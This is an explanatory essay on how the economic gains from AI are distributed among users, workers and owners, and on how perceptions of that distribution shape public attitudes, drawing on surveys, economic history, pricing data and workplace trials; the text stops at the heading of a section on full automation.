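# Who Gains from AI: Broad Benefit or a Wealthy Few, and How the Answer Shapes Public Attitudes

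## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once required human thought, such as writing, translating, programming or answering questions. A few companies build the most capable systems, and very many people use them. Since chatbots entered everyday life in the early 2020s, economists, executives, politicians and ordinary users have argued over who ends up better off. Some think nearly everyone benefits, while others think the benefits go mainly to the people who own the companies. Meanwhile, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five national surveys in the United States and found more critics of AI than enthusiasts in all of them.

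People often confuse two questions about the gains from AI. The first is factual and asks who gains from AI and who decides how it develops. Company accounts, wage data and prices are evidence on the first question, and its answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The second is psychological and asks whether believing that the gains go to a few people makes someone hostile to AI. It concerns the *perceived distribution*, meaning what people believe about who gains and who loses, whether or not they are right. *Hostility to AI* means a negative overall judgement of the technology or opposition to its spread. A parent who worries about cheating on homework but otherwise welcomes AI is not hostile in this sense.

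The answer to one question does not settle the other. Perhaps the gains spread widely, but most people believe they don't and resent it. Better information might then calm them. Or perhaps a few owners take most of the gains, but people dislike AI because they fear for their jobs or their children. A yearly dividend for every citizen might then be fair without reducing the hostility.

### Four things to distribute

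"Who gains" is still too vague to answer, because people can gain at least four different things from AI: use of the products, income, wealth, and control over decisions. Income is money that arrives over a period, such as wages or dividends, while wealth is the value of what someone owns at a given moment. Control, which only some people have, covers decisions about what to build, whom to sell it to, how fast to go and what precautions to take.

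Tern, an invented company, shows how much these can differ. It gives away a chatbot that 50 million people use, and it earns its money from businesses that pay for a faster version. It has 1,000 employees and 400 shareholders. Investors value the company at $20 billion, so the average shareholder's stake is worth $50 million. The founder's shares carry enough extra votes to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

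Use of Tern's product is spread very evenly, since a cleaner and a banker get the same free chatbot. Tern's income goes to 1,400 people and its wealth to 400. The founder alone controls the company and could start charging tomorrow, sign a contract with an army or pull out of a country, and the 50 million users could do nothing about it except leave. Use, income, wealth and control can also change independently. If Tern's share price doubles, the shareholders' wealth rises by $20 billion without any change in wages or dividends. A government could spread the wealth by giving every citizen a few non-voting shares, but the founder would stay in charge. It could also spread some of the control, without spreading income or wealth, by having a regulator oversee the founder.

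### The economists' terms

Suppose Tern has $1 billion left in a year after paying its suppliers, and $400 million of it goes to staff and $600 million to shareholders. (Taxes and wear on equipment complicate this in a real company.) The *labour share* is the part of income paid for work, here 40%, and the *capital share* is the part paid to owners of assets, here 60%.

Statisticians compute the same ratio for entire countries, and small choices of method change the result. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026), put the labour share of American nonfarm business at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) used a different measure, from the Commerce Department, in which pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the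 total income earned in producing the country's output. The bureau's figure excludes government, non-profit bodies and households. The takings of a barber who owns her shop are partly a wage and partly a profit, so the bureau counts as labour income what an employee in her sector would earn for the same hours.

A low labour share does not prove that workers have become poorer. If Tern's $1 billion grew to $2 billion and its payroll grew from $400 million to $600 million, the labour share would fall from 40% to 30%, but the same staff would be paid 50% more in total. A low labour share also does not prove that AI is responsible. In *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) reported that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprising productivity gains in the American economy so far predate AI.

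Neither share includes what Tern's users gain, because they pay nothing and so no income changes hands. Economists call this gain *consumer surplus*, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $12 a month to keep the chatbot, but gets it for free, has a surplus of $12 a month. If the average surplus is $5 a month, or $60 a year, Tern's 50 million users together gain $3 billion a year, five times what the shareholders receive. Yet each shareholder receives $1.5 million on average, which is 25,000 times the average user's $60. Both calculations are correct, and much of the quarrel over AI comes from which one people use. Those who add up the gains will say that users get most of them, while those who compare one person with another will say that the owners do.

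*Rent*, in economics, has little to do with what tenants pay. It is income above what would be needed to keep a firm or asset in use, usually because competition is weak. If Tern's owners would leave their money in the company for $200 million a year, because that is what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk, then $400 million of their $600 million is rent. A rival with an equally good chatbot would force Tern to cut its prices to business customers, and some of the rent would pass to them. Outsiders find rent hard to measure, since a return that looks excessive after a success may be what it took to get investors to risk a failure. The idea also applies between countries. The OECD, in *Artificial Intelligence markets*, argues that countries with weak AI industries of their own can adopt the technology and become more productive, but will capture only a limited share of the rents from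 developing it. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy.)

The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). If three people have incomes of $10,000 and a fourth has $50,000, the average income gap across all 16 ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves, is $15,000. Dividing that by twice the mean income, or $40,000, gives a coefficient of 0.375. If all four incomes double, the gap between top and bottom grows from $40,000 to $80,000 and everyone can buy more, but the coefficient stays at 0.375, so it cannot show whether people are getting richer. The coefficient also depends on what is being measured. Among Tern's 50 million users, it is 0 for access to the free chatbot and just under 1 for ownership of Tern's shares.

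### The layers of the industry

AI companies form a stack in which each layer supplies the next. Chips are the bottom layer. Nvidia designs most of the specialised processors, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds machines that chip factories need. Data centres are the next layer. Their operators, as the OECD describes, install the chips in servers and rely on energy suppliers and networks to run them. Cloud companies rent out much of this capacity. Chips and data centres together provide *compute*. Developers use compute, along with huge collections of text and images, to train models, the systems that turn a question into an answer. The economists Gambacorta and Shreeti count the training data as a separate layer. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, and an *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.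 Applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants, are the top layer and the only one most people see. *The AI Technology Stack* (Narechania, 2025) describes the stack as increasingly concentrated at each layer. The OECD's account is more mixed. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the price of language models, adjusted for quality, fell by nearly 80% and the number of their developers rose from 9 to 47, while a few suppliers continued to dominate chips and cloud services. Someone who says that AI is getting cheaper and someone who says that a handful of firms dominate it may therefore be looking at different layers.

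### How researchers measure opinion

Most evidence on the psychological question comes from surveys, whose accuracy depends heavily on how the pollster found the respondents. For a *probability sample*, researchers draw people at random, for instance by writing to randomly chosen addresses, and nobody can volunteer. People sign themselves up for an *opt-in panel*, usually for a small reward per survey, which attracts some who click through without reading. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) asked 11,114 opt-in respondents in the United States questions with only one believable answer. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social media platform that Mercer's team had invented. Pew Research Center had earlier run a test with 29,937 American adults and reported the result as *Opt-in samples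 are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

Respondents who say yes to everything distort rare opinions more than common ones. If 8% of respondents do this, an opinion that half the public holds will show up as 54%, which hardly matters, but an opinion that 2% hold will show up as 10%, five times too high. Pew Research Center warns of large errors on rare attitudes, and also on young and Hispanic Americans, groups that insincere respondents often claim to belong to. Roser cites a notorious case in which 20% of Americans under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust was a myth; Pew put the same question to its random panel and got 3%. The opt-in poll came from YouGov, a large polling company. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* explains that YouGov builds its samples from an opt-in panel. An opt-in poll that finds half the country uneasy about AI is therefore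 usable evidence, but if it finds that a tenth favours sabotaging data centres, the true share may be very small. Screening helps somewhat. When Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question, the share answering yes to at least 10 of 15 ordinary questions fell from 7% to 1%.

Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980) reports six tests in which offering a neutral answer to a random half of respondents substantially raised the number of neutral replies. The effect varies a lot by question. *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys* (Suzer Gurtekin, 2022) reports that 11% to 49% of telephone respondents take a middle answer if they hear it but would not volunteer it. It is unclear what these respondents mean by it. *Middle alternatives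 revisited* suggests that they may be truly neutral, have no opinion, or lean one way but prefer not to work out which. The same public can therefore look quite different in two polls. When Pew offered a middle answer on AI, 37% of Americans took it and only 9% said they were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked a differently worded question, and 34% said AI would do more good than harm. The 9% and 34% should not be compared directly, though critics outnumbered enthusiasts in both polls.

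The hardest problem is establishing cause. Suppose people who think AI enriches a few are also more likely to call it bad for society. The belief may have caused the dislike, but the reverse is equally possible. An illustrator who dislikes AI because she has lost commissions to image generators, for example, will readily agree with other criticism of it. Or both answers may come from a general distrust of big companies.

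Careless respondents can even create a link between answers where none exists. For example, a survey might ask 1,000 people about two unrelated statements, each of which 30% of sincere respondents agree with. If 100 of the 1,000 say yes to everything, 49% of those who agree with the first statement will also agree with the second, compared with 30% of those who disagree with the first. Better sampling reduces this problem, and a literature review by the polling firm Langer Research (2026) cites several studies in which the associations between answers differed between opt-in and probability samples. But no sampling method can show which of two sincere opinions came first.

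An experiment can test whether beliefs about who gains from AI affect attitudes toward it. Researchers randomly assign people to read either that AI's profits will go to a few investors or that the public will share them, then ask everyone what they think of AI. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the text. Such a difference shows that the belief can shift hostility, but not how much of the population's existing hostility comes from it. That depends on how many people hold the belief and how strongly.

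### Three positions

Critics of the industry argue that AI, as companies now build and sell it, mainly serves the people who own it, and that the public is right to resent this. Their opponents say that most of the gains go to users and workers, through cheap or free products and more productive, better-paid work. Others argue that under full automation, income will go to whoever owns the machines, because machines will be able to do all the work.

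## The case that AI mainly serves its owners

Critics of the AI industry seldom set out their case step by step, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. Companies build AI from writing, art and code that humanity produced together, and they keep the returns.
2. Building it takes so much compute, data and talent that only a few firms can do it.
3. Owners decide what the technology is for, and profit steers them towards replacing workers, even where this adds little to output.
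4. In the past, workers shared in the gains from new machines only when unions, laws and votes forced owners to share.
5. So AI will mainly serve its owners unless the public forces them to share.

The claim about humanity's common work is a moral one about who deserves the gains, while the other premises are about who will get them. Someone who thinks companies owe nothing for their training data could still accept the other premises and expect the owners to do best. The argument also leaves out consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, so users could gain a great deal even if every step is right.

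### A common stock of knowledge

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* (June 2026), Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator, compares AI with oil. Norway put its oil revenue into a state fund now worth more than $2 trillion, and Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a similar fund. Sanders argues that AI draws on a public resource far more valuable than oil, namely the books, songs, journalism, code and research of many generations. He says companies took most of it without permission or payment, so the public should own half of the largest ones. Speaking to Fortune (2026) and other reporters, Sanders added tweets and emails to the list, which makes almost everyone a contributor.

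Knowledge, unlike oil, is not used up when a company uses it. An author can still sell a novel after a model has trained on it. People also often reuse each other's knowledge without paying. A doctor buys textbooks but owes the researchers behind them nothing for each patient she treats, and a crime writer owes nothing to the inventor of the detective story. If drawing on earlier knowledge gave the public a claim to half of a company, the public would also have a claim to half of every drug maker, publisher and law firm.

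A defender of Sanders can answer that the doctor doesn't put the researchers out of work, whereas an image generator may take commissions from the illustrators whose pictures it was trained on. I think this is a good answer, but it supports a different remedy, paying the illustrators. Sanders combines two complaints, that companies stole from particular people and that they drew on a shared body of work. Companies would owe the particular people if the first is right, and everyone who contributed if the second is, including the Nigerians and Koreans whose writing is in the training data. A fund that pays all Americans and nobody else fits neither complaint very well.

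Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) restates the argument as one about windfalls, in which AI companies' gains are partly unearned because they get a valuable input without paying for it. This treats part of their profit as rent and avoids the question of who wrote what. But if dozens of firms can train on the same text, competition will pass most of the saving on to their customers. The argument from common knowledge is therefore incomplete without the claim about scale.

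### Whether scale keeps others out

*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, traces the industry's concentration to about 2012, when researchers were finding that existing algorithms improved substantially just by using more data and computing power. The big technology companies already had plenty of both, and the money to hire people who knew how to use them. Newcomers have had to rent computing from these companies and reach customers through their products. OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser when the US Justice Department was trying to make Google sell it, and Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign of how hard it is for a newcomer to find users on its own.

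Three of the six main players that Brennan and colleagues list (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) were founded in 2015 or later, and the OECD's count of language-model developers rose fivefold in just over two years. The advantages of scale have not kept new companies out of the market for models. Brennan and colleagues argue that these newcomers still depend on the large technology companies, since Microsoft backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. That argument is stronger for cloud services and chips than for models, where the newcomers compete directly with their backers.

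A new frontier developer may push down prices, but it adds only another small group of founders and investors, so a few people still make the big decisions. Talking Points Memo's *AI, ‘Populism’ and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* describes the AI boom as the work of "a very, very small number of individuals". Pointing to new entrants is therefore a weak reply to people who object to the concentration of control, though it is a good reply to those who predict high prices.

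Some critics go further and treat the companies' huge valuations as proof that owners are already taking money from everyone else. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that the valuations represent a transfer of wealth from users and small businesses to owners, whether or not there is a bubble. This seems wrong to me, because a valuation reflects the profits investors expect in the future. When the share price of Tern, the invented chatbot company, doubled, its customers paid nothing extra. If investors are right, customers will supply those profits later, presumably in return for something they want. If there is a bubble, the losers will mostly be investors who bought too late.

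### What owners choose to automate

Many economists expect new machines to raise wages by raising output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, call this belief the "productivity bandwagon" and explain how it can fail. An employer deciding whether to hire cares about what one more worker would add, which economists call marginal productivity. This can fall while average output per worker rises. In a call centre where 100 people answer 10,000 calls a day, for example, software might take over 9,000 calls, leaving ten people to answer the rest. Output per worker would rise from 100 calls to 1,000, but an eleventh person would have nothing to do.

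Workers may still benefit. Cheaper calls might attract so many more callers that the centre hires again, or customers might spend their savings in other industries, which then hire more people. Acemoglu and Johnson emphasise new tasks most, such as the design, repair and clerical work that railways and modern factories created.

These remedies depend on automation saving a lot of money, and Acemoglu worries about "so-so" automation, in which the machine is barely better than the person it replaces. Suppose a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine that can do the job costs $19. If the firm switches, it gains $1 an hour and the worker loses $20. A dollar is too little to cut prices much or create jobs elsewhere. A $2 machine would displace the same worker but save $18 an hour, which could go toward lower prices and new jobs. The firm has a reason to buy either machine because it does not bear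 the worker's loss.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), their book on a thousand years of technology, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that none of this is inevitable. They say developers could instead build AI that gives people better information for solving problems, and would build more of it if workers had a say. In a later lecture, Acemoglu warned that companies are using AI to automate more work.

Businesses often reply that competition forces them to automate. Acemoglu and Johnson answer that firms in countries with stronger labour institutions make different choices and still compete globally, which the economist Joshua Gans finds compelling in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*. This suggests that firms have some freedom in how they use machines, but not that anyone can steer what engineers invent. Noah Smith doubts that anyone can in Noahpinion's *Book review*. He complains that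 Acemoglu and Johnson sort inventions into good and bad after seeing what happened to wages. Electricity created new industries but also replaced a lot of human work, and the telegraph employed operators but replaced messengers. Smith also points to Acemoglu's research with Pascual Restrepo, which linked industrial robots to lower employment and wages but found that investment in information technology as a whole had no effect or a positive one.

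A simpler objection is that replacing workers isn't always the most profitable choice. If a tool lets the $20 worker produce an extra $5 an hour after paying for itself, the firm gains $5 an hour, compared with $1 from using the $19 machine instead. A profit-seeking firm will buy so-so automation only when nothing more profitable is available. Owners have an incentive to replace people, but they also have an incentive to make them more productive, and the premise needs evidence that the incentive to replace them is usually stronger.

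### The weavers and the long wait for higher wages

Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical evidence comes from the British cotton industry. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. The abundance of cheap yarn raised demand for weavers, so handloom weavers, who worked at home and set their own hours, prospered for a while.

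Then handloom weavers' pay collapsed, from about 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income could buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaging across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Few weavers could move into the new weaving factories, which employed only 11,000 people in 1820, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. The law stopped the weavers from bargaining collectively, and fewer than one man in ten could vote. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but he retracted that claim in a chapter published two years later.

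MIT Stone Center's *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* (2026), a summary of this research, attributes the collapse in handloom weavers' pay to the power loom, but the dates don't fit neatly. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, but weavers' pay was falling steadily from 1806, when people still wove almost all cotton cloth by hand. Meanwhile, the number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 to 240,000. Weaving was easy to learn, and the growing number of weavers probably caused some of the fall in pay that the summary attributes to machines.

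Historians also disagree about wages in the rest of the economy. Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, found that between 1780 and 1840 output per worker grew by 46% and real wages (pay adjusted for prices) by only 12%. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrected the output figure to 39%. He also cites two rival estimates of wage growth over the same period, 35% and 46.5%. The higher one would mean that wages outpaced output, but he sees no good reason to prefer either.

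Allen and Crafts disagree more sharply about labour's share of national income. Allen estimates that it fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th, while Crafts finds little change. They differ largely because Allen adjusted wages for the cost of what workers bought, while Crafts adjusted them for the price of what Britain produced, including cotton cloth, which was getting much cheaper. If the price of cloth falls and a mill owner keeps paying the same wage, that wage is worth more yards of cloth, even if it buys the worker no more bread. Crafts agrees that profits rose, from 17.2% of national income in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, but finds that they grew mainly at the expense of landowners.

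Loungani's (2023) review for the International Monetary Fund, *Live Long and Prosper*, quotes the claim in Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress* that machines "did not raise worker incomes for almost a hundred years". That is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Johnson's later article, which reports wide agreement that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s. Counting from the 1770s, workers waited about 60 years for steady wage growth, which is still longer than a working life, though more optimistic estimates would shorten the wait.

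The historical record gives less support to the claim that owners share only under pressure. Allen explains the later rise in wages without mentioning unions or votes. In his model, new technology increased the demand for capital, which raised profits, and capitalists saved and invested part of those profits. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose along with output. Real wages were also growing decades before most British working men could vote. Smith adds that wages soared in China while its garment workers were using later versions of the same British machines, and China has neither independent unions nor competitive elections. Acemoglu and Johnson make a more careful claim than the premise in the list. They say wages are *unlikely* to rise when workers can't push for a share, and they treat useful new tasks as equally necessary. Political pressure probably explains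 changes in working conditions, such as the end of factory work for very young children, better than it explains when wages began to rise.

### Critics who think AI is weak and critics who think it is powerful

The critics agree that a few companies have too much power but disagree about whether those companies have built anything remarkable. Sanders calls AI "almost certainly" the most transformational technology in history. *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, presents fears of such a powerful technology as symptoms of hype, which companies use to justify taking data and replacing meaningful work with worse jobs. Muldowney's *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (2025), published in Bender and Hanna's newsletter, accused Sanders of "platforming boosterism". Bender and Hanna returned to the subject in a podcast episode, *Bernie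 Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), after Sanders hosted a panel on whether AI threatens human existence.

Other critics are harder to classify. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI* (2025), likens the leading companies to colonial empires that seize other people's resources, a comparison that does not depend on how capable the models are. Brennan and colleagues want the public to fight the companies' power, a position similar to Sanders's, but they also write that AI often doesn't work well and that the market is a bubble. Their judgement of the technology, from June 2025, is outdated because models have improved a great deal since. Even Talking Points Memo, which is not friendly to the industry, says AI has made its own programmers vastly more productive.

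The disagreement matters most when critics propose policies. Half of the industry's shares could be worth trillions of dollars to the public if Sanders is right about AI, but far less if Bender and Hanna are right that it is a bubble. CEPR, a left-leaning research centre in Washington, opposes an AI wealth fund partly because it thinks debating one helps inflate the bubble.

The two views also imply different things about who is gaining now. Brennan and colleagues reported that AI companies were losing money on every user and that OpenAI had lost $5 billion. A company that sells below cost is passing its investors' money to its users, which doesn't obviously serve its owners. Brennan and colleagues argue, however, that the big technology firms profit from the data-centre boom even if AI disappoints. That may be true of a company that rents out computing power, but it doesn't help the shareholders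 of a developer that never makes a profit.

Critics of both kinds worry about jobs, but their arguments depend on how capable AI is. The worry about so-so automation is that mediocre AI eliminates jobs and gives society little in return. If AI is as powerful as Sanders thinks, it would produce large savings that could pay for lower prices and new work, so the worry is that machines will do the new work too.

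## The case that most of the gains go to users and workers

Optimists argue that competition forces the owners of AI to give most of the gains away, whatever the owners want. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, called innovation in a market economy "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio", arguing that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value (Andreessen, 2023). He also argued that a fall in prices is as good as a raise for everyone who buys the product, and that technology pushes wages up by making workers more productive. He had earlier imagined that AI able to do anything humans can would push American growth to 100% a year and make the cost of goods collapse (Fortune, 2023).

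### Why inventors keep so little

The 2% comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, a 2004 paper by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Schumpeterian profits are what innovators earn beyond the normal return on their money and risk, so they are a kind of rent. No statistical office records them, so Nordhaus inferred them using equations that link profits to productivity growth, which he applied to American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Faster productivity growth should raise profits if innovators keep most of what they save, and mostly lower prices if they keep little. Nordhaus concluded that innovators had captured 2.2% of the total gain. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains the result for general readers.

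The share is so small mainly because rivals copy innovations. Suppose a bakery invents an oven that cuts the cost of a batch of bread from $500 to $400. While its rivals still spend $500, the bakery can charge just under $500 and keep nearly all of the $100 saving. Then the rivals build similar but slightly worse ovens that cut their cost to $403. They can now undercut any price above $403, so the bakery keeps $3 of the saving and its customers get $97.

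Inventors profit most at the start, before others copy their inventions. Nordhaus estimated that they began with about 7% of the gain and lost about a fifth of their remaining profit each year. At those rates, an invention that saved $100 a year for ten years would earn its inventor about $31 of the $1,000 total. The inventor's share would keep shrinking after that, because customers would still be saving money when the profit was almost gone.

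Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, used the result to explain the dot-com bubble. An alchemist who learned to make gold from lead would not stay rich, since gold would soon be plentiful and cheap. Nordhaus argued that investors in the 1990s forgot this when they bid computer-related firms up to more than $4 trillion. Andreessen, an investor who takes his 2% figure from Nordhaus, also calls AI "our alchemy", the same comparison Nordhaus used to explain why investors overpaid. If AI companies will keep only 2% of the value they create, their share prices are justified only if the total gain is enormous.

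The 2.2% also excludes part of what owners receive, the normal return on capital, and AI needs a great deal of capital. A company that spends $100 billion on data centres and earns an ordinary 8% on them receives $8 billion a year, none of which is Schumpeterian profit. Some buyers can also lose heavily even when the average gain to buyers is large. Britain's handloom weavers could buy cheaper cloth, but they lost far more in pay than they saved on cloth.

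The figure is an average over a whole economy and half a century. Some inventions are much harder to copy than an oven, so the optimists also need evidence that AI is easy to copy.

### Falling prices and quick imitation

Developers charge business customers by the token, a chunk of text that is often shorter than a word. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. The price drop may overstate the saving, because many newer models work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more tokens.

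*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by pricing results instead of tokens. It counts the tokens each model needed to complete tests in science, mathematics and programming, then multiplies by the lowest price available. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The OECD estimates a much slower decline, of nearly 80% in a little over two years. The estimated pace evidently depends a lot on the method, but all the estimates show a decline.

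Prices might have fallen only because AI became cheaper to run. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues compared closed models with open-weight ones, which rival sellers can all offer, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run. Closed models' prices fell only slightly faster than open-weight ones, which suggests that shrinking profit margins played a modest part. Better algorithms mattered most, cutting costs about threefold a year. This weakens the optimists' case less than it might seem to, because a monopolist could have kept much of the saving, and here it went to buyers.

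The market for models looks competitive. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch among hundreds of models. During 2025 the number of organisations whose models it offered rose from 43 to 85, and the number of companies running models for customers rose from 27 to 90. The most popular model usually lost its lead within a few months. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in the year.

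Open-weight models tend to follow the best closed ones within months and cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet their share of use stayed below 30%. Most customers were apparently willing to pay ten times as much for something the tests did not measure, perhaps reliability or familiarity. The open-weight share may be growing. A more recent count in Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put it at 69% on OpenRouter, but that marketplace is built for switching between models, so its users probably switch more quickly than other customers. Demirer and colleagues also found that most firms using several models gave more than 90% of their business to one of them.

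Low prices might not last. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets developers' pricing as a sign that they are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. If so, investors are subsidizing some of what users now enjoy and will want to recover that money. Open-weight models limit how far prices could rise, at least for customers who don't need the best models, but only as long as someone keeps paying to train them and giving them away.

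Andreessen also argues that the president and a homeless man use the same chatbot, just as they drink the same Coke, an example he borrows from Andy Warhol. This was truer in 2023 than it is now. A given level of ability has been getting cheaper, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. OpenAI once spent about $3,000 per task to run one of its models on a reasoning test. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, as customers kept moving to better models. Getting last year's ability at a tenth of the price is pure gain for someone who wants help with a tax form, but it is worth less to a small law firm whose opponent in court can afford this year's models.

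### Who improved most in workplace trials

Cheap AI helps people as buyers, and optimists expect it to help them as workers too, especially the least skilled. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for this. It followed 5,172 customer-support agents, mostly in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' questions about software by text chat. Starting in late 2020, 1,636 of them got an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and suggested replies, which agents could ignore. Its makers had trained it on old chats, giving extra weight to those of the best agents.

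Only two trainers ran the introductory sessions, so agents got the assistant at different times. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare changes in each agent's work with changes over the same months among agents who didn't have it. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. The gain was 36% among the least skilled fifth, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. Some agents seem to have learned from the assistant, because after a few months they also worked faster when the software had crashed, although crashes were too rare to be sure.

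Other trials found similar results. ICLE's *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review from a think tank that argues against much new AI regulation, describes an experiment with 453 professionals in which ChatGPT cut the time they needed for their tasks by about 40% and helped the weaker ones most. In field experiments with nearly 5,000 programmers, an AI tool raised the number of tasks they finished by 26%, with larger gains for juniors. Less skilled translators gained about four times as much from AI as more skilled ones. But consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem just beyond its abilities did worse than those without it, because they trusted plausible wrong answers.

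The trials measure output rather than income, so they don't directly test the optimists' claim. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring. Managers told them that bonuses for hitting targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so faster agents may well have earned more at first. But an employer can raise the targets once everyone is faster. It can also hire fewer people, since 87 agents can now do what 100 did before. The most skilled agents have particular reason to worry, because the assistant was trained on their chats and makes novices closer substitutes for them. On the other hand, cheaper support may attract more customers, and novices who would once have quit or failed may keep their jobs. Fewer of the newer agents left after they got the assistant.

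### Whether faster workers earn more

Andreessen's claim that technology drives wages up is a version of the "productivity bandwagon", which Acemoglu and Johnson say can fail. Denmark is a good place to test the claim because its statistics office can link survey answers to official pay records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including accountants, journalists and software developers. It compared how pay changed for chatbot users and non-users after chatbots arrived. Two years after ChatGPT's release, using a chatbot had made no detectable difference to earnings or hours, and the data rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users and of those who reported large productivity gains.

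In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated an average time saving of 3% and ruled out effects on earnings above 1%, so less than about a third of the saving reached users' pay. It is less clear who got the rest, but employers or their customers probably received some of it, because 85% of users in the later survey said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work.

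An optimist can fairly answer that the same data show no sign of chatbots destroying jobs, and that pay adjusts slowly. The earnings of users who moved to a new occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, though people who change occupation may be unusually ambitious. Comparing users with non-users also can't detect a rise or fall in pay that affects everyone in an occupation. The records end in December 2024, so they cover only the weaker chatbots of the first two years.

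The trials may be least reliable as a guide to beginners' prospects. Inexperienced workers improved most in the trials, but they benefit only if they are hired. ICLE's review cites US payroll data in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by roughly 16% relative to trend after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard saw a similar decline among young Danes, but it was no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, which suggests that something other than chatbots was responsible, at least in Denmark.

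### What the developers themselves expect

The heads of two leading developers agree with Andreessen that AI will create abundance, but don't share his confidence that markets will spread it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, in *Three Observations* (2025), wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year and that many goods will eventually become dramatically cheaper. But he expected luxury goods and scarce resources such as land to become more expensive, and warned that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but was less confident that it would reduce inequality. He has since forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Both men profit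 when people believe AI is this powerful, which is a reason to discount both their promises and their warnings.

Altman's remark about land limits the claim that lower prices are as good as a raise, which holds only for the things that get cheaper. A family that spends a third of its income on housing could pay almost nothing for software, legal advice and medical diagnosis while its largest bill keeps rising.

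Even if prices fall across the board and Nordhaus's 2.2% holds for AI, the owners could become richer than anyone in history. Suppose AI adds $10 trillion a year to the world's output. Innovators would get $220 billion, or $22 million a year for each of 10,000 large shareholders. The rest, divided equally among 8 billion people, would be about $1,200 each. Andreessen and Sanders could accept these figures and still disagree about whether to call the result philanthropy or oligarchy.

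Nordhaus's percentage might not hold, or might no longer matter, if AI could do nearly all work. From 1948 to 2001, firms needed workers, and most households bought the cheaper goods with earnings from work. A person with no wage and no assets could be unable to afford goods even after prices fell by 90%.

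## The case that full automation would make ownership decisive

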